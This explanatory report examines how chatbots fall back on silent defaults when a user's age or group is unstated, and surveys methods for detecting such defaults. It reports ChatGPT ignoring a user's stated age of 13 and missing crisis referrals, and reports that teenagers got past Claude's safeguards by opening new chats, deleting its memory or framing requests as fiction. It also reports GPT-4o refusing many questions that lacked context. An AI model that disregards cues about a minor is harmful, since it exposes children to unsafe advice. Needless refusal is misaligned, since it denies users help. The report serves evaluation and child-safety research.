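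The institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts in July and early August 2026, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after ChatGPT for Teens launched. Comparing the two rounds makes it easier to see what changed, although any other updates to ChatGPT in those weeks would also affect the results. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

Some of the failures happened on accounts that OpenAI already treated as belonging to teenagers. ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the referrals to crisis services that the institute thought necessary. It fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe kinds of harm. Despite the new rules, it also kept talking like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, but it continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay.

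Suicidal adults need crisis referrals too, so a missed referral doesn't necessarily show an adult default. The friendly tone is closer to a sign of one, because it departs from the under-18 rules and ChatGPT had the information it needed to apply them. Parental alerts failed in another way. None arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so a child in sudden distress on a new account might not trigger one.

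The clearest case of ignoring a stated age involved ChatGPT accounts that testers had registered as belonging to adults. Over many days of testing, none of these accounts switched to teen mode, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The stated age was in the conversation, but the system that chooses the mode did not act on it. The testers may have looked like adults in other ways, such as when they were active, and the test does not show how often real 13-year-olds go undetected. Still, someone who registers as an adult and then says they are 13 gives OpenAI good reason to be unsure of their age, and its written rule is to apply teen mode when it is unsure.

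Claude can answer teenagers less cautiously when it no longer has any sign of their age. In a test of Claude, Common Sense Media (2026) found that teenagers could get detailed information about harmful substances by opening a new conversation. Claude also keeps a profile of each user, which the user can edit or delete, and it gave less restricted answers once teenagers had removed what it remembered about them. Presenting a request as fiction had a similar effect.

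Those replies to a fresh conversation are consistent with the constitution, under which Claude adjusts to signs of a minor and otherwise assumes an adult. In the terms used for other defaults, this looks like a selection failure, because the more careful answer was available but depended on the user's age, which had been lost. The ChatGPT failure is harder to excuse, since the user had just given their age. Better memory would help with the first failure but not with ChatGPT's. Studies that state a child's age in the prompt, such as the comparison of advice on giving up smoking, measure neither problem, because the model always has the age.

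### The dispute over protection and privacy

Child-safety advocates want chatbots to put protection first when a user's age is uncertain. The Youth AI Safety Institute called on OpenAI to pause its marketing of ChatGPT for Teens and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the product is safe for them. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reports the group's advice that nobody under 18 use the product. The advocates base their case on the size of the possible harm and on the difficulty a child in trouble has in asking for different rules. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's principles, also favours more protection for younger users, but accepts that children may benefit from AI tools if they balance them with human contact.

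Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long opposed age checks online. Some adults have no suitable ID, and others will avoid asking about their health or sexuality if they have to show their face first. Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals.

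OpenAI's design reduces some of the privacy risk. OpenAI doesn't receive the ID or selfie, and Persona deletes them within seven days. People can also keep using ChatGPT in teen mode without verifying their age. But an adult who doesn't want OpenAI to infer their age from their habits can stop it only by going through the identity check, if the account offers one. People who object to both can avoid them only by leaving ChatGPT. Age inference also requires analysing every adult's behaviour to find the minors, and it resembles the guesses models make about gender and income from a single question.

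Critics concerned with free expression add that restrictions can harm the teenagers they are meant to protect. A 16-year-old with an eating disorder may need frank information about it, and a filter that cannot tell that information from content promoting extreme diets could block both. The h in the arithmetic above would then be negative for some questions, because the adult answer would be better for the minor too. Advocates can reply that this is a reason to write better answers for teenagers rather than give them the adult version.

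OpenAI's announcement and help page don't give the share of minors its age predictor misses or the share of adults it wrongly flags, so readers can't tell whether teen mode mostly misses its intended users or mostly catches other people. The advocates would be right that parents cannot rely on the predictor if it misses 30% of minors, and the critics would be right that it restricts people on a large scale if it flags 20% of adults.

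Some protections work without knowing the user's age. A referral to a crisis line helps a suicidal person of 14 or 40, and few adults lose much if a chatbot stops implying that it has feelings for them. Applying such rules to everyone would reduce the harm from misclassifying users and leave age prediction for topics where adults and teenagers need different answers. This approach would not help a parent who asks about a baby, because the chatbot could correctly identify the user as an adult and still not know the baby's age.

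### Whether a published default is still silent

OpenAI wrote in the October 2025 Model Spec that it provides transparency about its models' behaviour "primarily through this Model Spec". Anyone can read that document or Claude's constitution, but few 13-year-olds will. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic considers the constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version for ordinary users.

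Regulators and researchers can now see these defaults. The Youth AI Safety Institute could compare ChatGPT's behaviour with OpenAI's own rules because OpenAI had published them. But a default that appears only in a long policy document is still silent for a child in the middle of a conversation, because nothing in the reply reveals it. Similarly, the disclaimer about children on the old drug labels did not reach parents.

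ChatGPT's account settings show users whether they are being treated as under 18 or as adults, and users get an email if an age prediction moves them into teen mode. An adult mistaken for a teenager is therefore notified by email, but a minor mistaken for an adult would have to open the settings and recognise the error.

More prominent notice would not necessarily fix this. The parent of a sick baby wants the right dose and will correct a wrong assumption about age, but a teenager may prefer the adult version. A message saying "this answer assumes you are over 18" could confirm to the teenager that the false birth date worked. For the same reason, asking for the user's age is a weaker remedy here than in medicine. On Claude.ai, a teenager who answers truthfully could lose the account. Briefly's *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage* reports that Anthropic also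 planned to estimate users' ages rather than rely only on the ages they give.

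## Methods for detecting a silent default

A parent who doesn't know that age matters won't notice that a chatbot has ignored it, and a teenager may be glad to get an answer meant for adults. Developers, hospitals and outside researchers therefore have to look for silent defaults themselves. Their method depends mostly on whether they already know which group to check and whether their records show who belongs to it.

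### Disaggregated evaluation

If the records do show it, a tester can score the system separately for each group. The tester chooses the groups before seeing any results, labels every test case with its group, and calculates the same score for each one. Suppose a system is right for 95% of adults and 60% of children, and children make up 0.8% of the cases. Its overall accuracy is

0.992 × 95% + 0.008 × 60% = 94.7%

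The average is only 0.3 percentage points below the adult figure, while the separate scores differ by 35 points.

A random test set of 10,000 cases would contain about 80 children, and the system would get about 48 of them right. A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit such a result reasonably well. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

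where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of people. For 48 out of 80, it runs from 49% to 71%. Wilson's interval copes better with small groups. With z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 49% to 70%. Both ranges are far below 95%, so 80 children are enough to expose a gap this large.

Suppose that eight of the 80 are infants and the system gets five of them right. Wilson's interval runs from 31% to 86%. A system with 95% accuracy would do this badly only about six times in 1,000, so the result is good evidence that infants fare worse than adults. But the interval is too wide to tell whether the system fails most infants or only one in seven. If the system got all eight right, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying no uncertainty, while Wilson's would run from 68% to 100%.

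In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), Wald intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 91.4% of the time for groups of 10 and 95.6% for groups of 200. Bootstrapping, a common technique that resamples the same few people, doesn't solve the problem. If the system was right about everyone in a group of eight infants, every resample will also show a perfect score. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends Bayesian intervals when any count is in single digits.

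Smaller gaps take far more people to detect. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical risk models, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap reliably requires about 8,000 patients per group. None of the 78 subgroups in its test was that large. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

*meval* (2025), a paper on software for this kind of analysis, points out that combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Four age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups and three types of scanner produce 120 combinations. If a tester checks each one at the usual 5% significance level, about six will show a gap by chance even if the system works equally well for everyone. A stricter level reduces these false alarms but makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect.

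A finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the group was too small for the test to detect one. In one experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers planted a gap of 0.15 in the data. Their method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an unconfirmed gap as unresolved and publishing the group's size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. For groups too small to test, it suggests looking at other evidence, such as which facts the system uses.

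A tester can also deliberately sample more members of the group. Measuring an accuracy of about 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 children. A random sample would need about 46,000 people to include that many, but a children's hospital could supply them.

Disaggregated evaluation can't reveal a group that nobody recorded, or one that the chosen categories hide. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) analysed chest X-rays with unusually rich records, but its labelled comparison divided patients by age only at 60. A problem with the youngest patients would have been hidden in the results for the whole younger group. Separate scores also can't show whether a gap comes from a knowledge failure or a selection failure.

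### The stated-versus-unstated test

A tester can distinguish those two causes by asking the same question with the group left out and then with each group named. Take the question about how to get mucus out of a child's throat. The tester asks each version 20 times, in a new conversation each time because chatbots vary their replies, and records whether the reply recommends water. The results might look like this:

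| Version of the question | Replies that recommend water |
|---|---|
| Age left out | 18 of 20 |
| "my six-year-old" | 19 of 20 |
| "my two-month-old" | 1 of 20 |
| "my child Sam" (control) | 17 of 20 |

The replies without an age closely match those for a six-year-old, so the reference population is older children. Stating that the child is two months old removes the dangerous advice to give water from almost every reply, so the model can usually give the right answer for infants but doesn't when the age is missing. If 16 of the 20 replies about the two-month-old had still recommended water, the cause would be mainly missing knowledge. A result such as 8 of 20 would suggest a mix of missing knowledge and a silent default.

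The child's name is a control, because it adds a detail that shouldn't change the advice. Adding the name lowers the count by one reply, compared with 17 for adding the infant's age, so extra detail alone doesn't explain the larger drop. The tester should also include a question with the same answer at every age, such as how many millilitres are in a teaspoon. If mentioning a two-month-old changes that answer, the model is reacting to the mention of a baby for reasons unrelated to what babies need.

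The majority group is another useful control, because naming a group can improve answers even for the people the default suits. Veselovsky and colleagues found that models did worse on English questions about the United States when the question didn't name the country. If naming the group improves answers more for a minority than for the majority, that is evidence of a default against the minority.

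It's safer to score a specific fact, such as whether the reply recommends water, than the overall similarity of two replies, because naming a group can lower similarity just by prompting a few extra sentences. If another model does the scoring, the tester should compare its scores with those of people or a second model. Mor-Lan and colleagues used a different judge to rescore their test, which asks questions that don't name a country, and the new scores for American bias correlated almost perfectly with the originals (r = 0.99).

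Outsiders can run the test on any public chatbot because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. But the tester has to think of the right group to name. Someone who compared only six-year-olds with teenagers would get "water is fine" from every version and conclude that age didn't matter.

### Asking rate

A chatbot can ask which group a question concerns instead of guessing. The asking rate is the share of questions with group-dependent answers for which the model asks about the group or gives a conditional answer, such as separate advice for each age band. A model could score 100% by asking about the group every time, so the test also needs questions for which the group is irrelevant.

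Suppose a tester uses 100 questions whose answers depend on age and 100 whose answers don't. Model A responds to 90 of the age-dependent questions with a question about age or a conditional answer, but it also responds to 60 of the others with a needless question about age. For Model B, the counts are 70 and 5. Subtracting the needless rate from the useful rate gives A a score of 0.30 and B a score of 0.65.

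That score treats both mistakes as equally bad, and assumes that questions that depend on age are as common as those that don't. If only 10 in every 100 real questions depend on age, A would miss one of them and ask needlessly on about 54 of the others. B would miss three and ask needlessly on four or five. A is the better choice only if a missed question does at least about 25 times as much harm as a needless one.

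The best control is the same question with the missing fact supplied. If a model still asks for a child's age after the parent has given it, its question is not prompted by the age being missing, so the asking rate overstates how well it recognises missing information.

The scoring also has to separate clarifying questions from refusals. When Veselovsky and colleagues gave GPT-4o no cultural context, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about personal names, which they attribute to safeguards against cultural bias. A refusal avoids a wrong answer, but it doesn't help the user get the right one unless the model also explains what information is missing. Mor-Lan and colleagues classed the list of phone codes by country as intrusion, but it should count here as a conditional answer.

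Asking for a missing fact is useful only if the model then uses the reply, so a tester can supply the fact in a second message and score the final answer. A chatbot that asks the child's age, learns that the child is two months old and still recommends water has a knowledge failure, which a tester would miss by measuring only how often the chatbot asks.

### Probes of a model's internal picture of its user

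The methods so far judge a model by its replies. If researchers have access to the model itself, they can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the user from those numbers. For a group such as teenagers, it calculates

probability = σ(θ · x)

where x is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights learned from examples, and σ converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1.

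Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on a version of Meta's Llama 2. For training data, they had language models role-play users with an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added a line such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and recorded the activations at the end of that line. On conversations not used in training, the probes identified the assigned group 94% to 98% of the time.

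A probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's answers, so the researchers also shifted the activations towards one group or another while the model answered 30 questions per attribute. They used a second set of probes to find the direction of each shift. GPT-4 then matched the replies to the groups, correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one example, the model's original answer included both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers shifted the activations towards low socioeconomic status, the answer was that there were no direct flights.

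They also showed the predictions to 19 people as they chatted. After six messages, the predictions of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the display showed him as a woman, so even a wrong prediction could explain the replies.

The probe's high accuracy on role-played conversations is weaker evidence that the model has an internal picture of its user than it first appeared. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier only on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations. It identified age correctly 98% of the time, the same as the probe, and came within two percentage points of the probe on the other attributes. The role-played users had made their group obvious, so a probe could do well by picking up their wording.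 Garg notes that this doesn't show the model lacks such a picture. The experiment with changed activations is better evidence that it has one, but pushing a model towards "low income" shows only that changing the activations can affect its answers, not that its picture of the user normally does.

Neplenbroek and colleagues controlled the wording more tightly. They trained probes on introductions that either stated the user's group or gave no information about it, then applied the probes to scripted conversations. In Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time after a chat with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% after a neutral chat. Yet when the user asked "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers, so asking a chatbot what it assumes is a poor substitute for a probe.

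Probes can give misleading results outside the kind of text they were trained on. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that stated the user's group outright. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of a perfect 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

In a different method, Holmov and colleagues show one copy of a model a real conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. They then compress the first copy's activations into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy that hasn't seen the conversation. They train the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. Editing the 128 numbers changed 78% of the targeted answers about the user in Llama 3.1, compared with 21% for ordinary edits to the activations. But editing the numbers also changed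 37% of the answers about other attributes.

The average of these compressed pictures is close to a direct reading of a default user. In all three models tested, that user was male, European and middle-income. Holmov and colleagues caution that the average partly reflects who appears in their collection of conversations. The gender question also had no "unknown" option, so the models had to pick a gender, as in the DAIQ study. The 13 attributes did not include age.

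Yan, Wu and Le (2026) included age in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at their group, then asked five models to recommend films. Hints that the user was a child changed the recommendations in all five models. Hints that the user was an adult changed them in only two, and hints that the user was white changed them in none. One explanation is that the models already assumed a white adult, so those hints added nothing. Another is that the hints for white users were less distinctive. The study wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart.

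The probes used by Neplenbroek and colleagues gave the opposite result for age. During neutral conversations, they increasingly classified users of Llama and Gemma as children. Because probes trained on stated facts work so poorly on other text, the change in recommendations is probably better evidence of how a model treats an unknown user.

Yan and colleagues found that larger changes in a model's activations often came with larger changes in its recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the part of the activations linked to a group significantly reduced the stereotyped recommendations in only 7 of 18 settings. In three of those seven, it left recommendations linked to the user's other characteristics unchanged. Neplenbroek and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to reset the models to "no information" about the user, and some answers mentioned the stereotyped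 group even more often.

For now, probes are more useful for finding a default than for removing it. If changing a model's activations to indicate an infant produced the right advice about water, that would also show a selection failure. Outsiders can run this test only on models that developers release in full.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery can be used when nobody knows which group to check. It sorts a system's test cases into clusters of similar cases and checks whether any cluster has unusually poor results. Bissoto and colleagues applied it to a model that detects enlarged hearts in adult-style chest X-ray data, using 22,281 test images.

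The researchers first ran each image through CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to get a numerical description of its content. They combined this description with the heart model's prediction and used a statistical clustering method to sort the images into 15 groups. They then calculated the heart model's accuracy in each group and compared each group's records with everyone else's to find what its members had in common.

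Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by labels such as sex, race and age. In one discovered group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. Another group contained many patients with pacemakers.

The range is wider partly because the clustering uses the model's predictions. It can therefore group together images that the model classifies as showing enlarged hearts, and almost every normal heart in such a group will be a false alarm. This happened in the group with 61% accuracy, where the model correctly identified only 2% of normal hearts. Such a group shows where the model is overconfident but may not correspond to any recognisable kind of patient.

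Some of the groups remained unexplained. Two groups had similar records, both with tubes and other medical devices, but the model detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. A hospital could still send such cases to a specialist, as Bissoto and colleagues suggest, without knowing why the results differed.

The groups also depend on the tool that describes the images. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical material, they found a group of older patients that the first analysis had missed. They also tested the method by planting two artificial marks in the images, and it separated all four combinations. They designed those marks to have a strong effect, so the test doesn't show how well the method finds subtler groups.

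The method also works poorly for very small groups. The smallest cluster held 223 images, about 1% of the test set. Eight infants would probably end up inside a larger cluster, where their errors would barely affect the score. If the test set contains no infants, the method cannot detect errors on them.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

A group missing from the data may still show up when the system is in use, because its members look different from the people the system was trained on. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs measures how far each new case is from the training examples. With a single measurement, the distance is

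d = |x − average| / standard deviation

Suppose adults' hearts fill 45% of the chest's width on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A healthy newborn's heart at 55% is then 3.3 standard deviations above that average, so an alarm set at 2 standard deviations would flag it. Real systems combine hundreds of measurements and account for the correlations among them.

As with age prediction, most alarms for a rare group will be false. If the alarm flags 90% of children and 5% of adults, and children make up 0.8% of patients, only 13% of flagged patients are children. Staff who see seven false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all of them.

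An alarm can also miss inputs that a person would easily recognize as strange. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how likely an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than photographs of animals and vehicles. An alarm could similarly miss an infant's X-ray if it relies on features that infants and adults share.

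For chatbots, the method fails at a more basic level. A parent's question about mucus is short, common and in plain English, so nothing in it is unfamiliar. The problem is that the question leaves out a fact, and the method can't detect the omission because it examines only what the question contains.

### Worst-group training

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a system can improve its score by doing slightly better for adults and much worse for children. Worst-group training instead minimises the error of whichever group currently does worst:

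ordinary training: minimise Σ_g (share of g × error for g)

worst-group training: minimise the largest error for any g

Suppose one version of a system has an error rate of 5% for adults and 40% for children, and another has 8% and 15%. If children make up 0.8% of cases, the average error rates are 5.3% and 8.1%, so ordinary training selects the first version. Worst-group training selects the second, because its highest error rate for either group is 15% instead of 40%.

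This is mainly a remedy, but it can also help diagnose a problem. If children's results improve without any new data, the training set already contained a usable pattern that ordinary training had underused. The developer has to supply group labels, which can come from slice discovery. Bissoto and colleagues used their pacemaker cluster for these labels. On images with separate pacemaker annotations, the model's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to enlarged and normal hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Those annotations covered only 200 test images, so the gain could be due to chance.

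Worst-group training can fail when a large neural network memorises its training data. In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues pointed out that a network that fits every training example has almost no error in any group, so the method has little to correct. The network can still do badly on new members of a small group. The method worked much better in their experiments when they kept the network from fitting the training data too closely, for example by stopping training early.

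Worst-group training also can't supply a missing fact, such as whether the patient is a child. If a system has to choose one dose for adults who need 500 mg and children who need 150 mg, the dose with the smallest worst-group error is 325 mg, which is 175 mg too low for adults and 175 mg too high for children.

### Reports of harm after release

Some defaults will get through every test. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected harm from doctors, patients and companies, and look for combinations that occur more often than expected. A common measure compares two proportions:

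reporting ratio = share of reports about the group that mention the harm / share of other reports that mention it

Suppose a similar database for chatbots held 100 reports about advice for infants, 20 of which involved unsafe fluids, and 1,900 reports about everyone else, 19 of which did. The rates would be 20% and 1%, a ratio of 20. That would justify an urgent look at what chatbots tell parents of babies. It wouldn't show how often the advice is dangerous, because nobody knows how many parents asked and got a safe answer. Sutherland's 1959 report of three newborn deaths had the same limitation, which the controlled trial in Los Angeles then overcame.

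Reports of harm can reveal a group that no tester thought of, and they come from real use instead of invented questions. But they arrive only after someone has been hurt and someone suspects the cause. A hospital that records a baby's low sodium may never learn that a chatbot recommended giving the baby water. Doctors treating newborns with chloramphenicol took years to connect the babies' deaths to the drug, even though they had prescribed it. Minor harms, such as a student never hearing about a grant, would rarely lead to a report.

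A useful report would include the whole conversation, the version of the model and the age of the person the advice was for. An investigator could then ask the same version the same question with the age added. If the advice became safe, the report would have revealed a selection failure. Companies often replace their models within months, so they would need to keep old versions available for this test.

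### Comparison of the methods

The methods work best together. For example, a developer could use slice discovery or user reports to find a group, then use the stated-versus-unstated test to find the cause.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it misses | Separates knowledge from selection failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaggregated evaluation | Group labels and enough people in each group | The size of a gap between known groups | Unrecorded groups, and small gaps in small groups | No, unless the test also varies whether the group is named |
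| Stated-versus-unstated test | A group to name and an answer to check | Which group the default answer fits | Groups the tester doesn't think of | Yes |
| Asking rate | Questions for which the group matters and others for which it doesn't | Whether the model recognises that a fact is missing | Wrong answers after the user replies | Only with a second message that supplies the fact |
| Internal probes | Full access to the model | Assumptions that the replies don't reveal | Assumptions about attributes the researchers didn't choose | Partly, if changing the activations produces the right answer |
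| Slice discovery | Many test cases with known answers | Groups that nobody labelled | Very small or absent groups | No |
| Alarms for unfamiliar inputs | Examples of familiar inputs | People unlike those in the training data | Ordinary questions that leave out a fact | No |
| Worst-group training | Group labels or discovered clusters | Patterns in the data that ordinary training neglected | Groups with no examples, and facts missing at the time of use | Partly, if results improve without new data |
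| Reports after release | People who notice a harm and report it | Harms and groups that testers didn't foresee | Minor harms, and harms nobody connects to the system | Only if an investigator can repeat the conversation with the group named |
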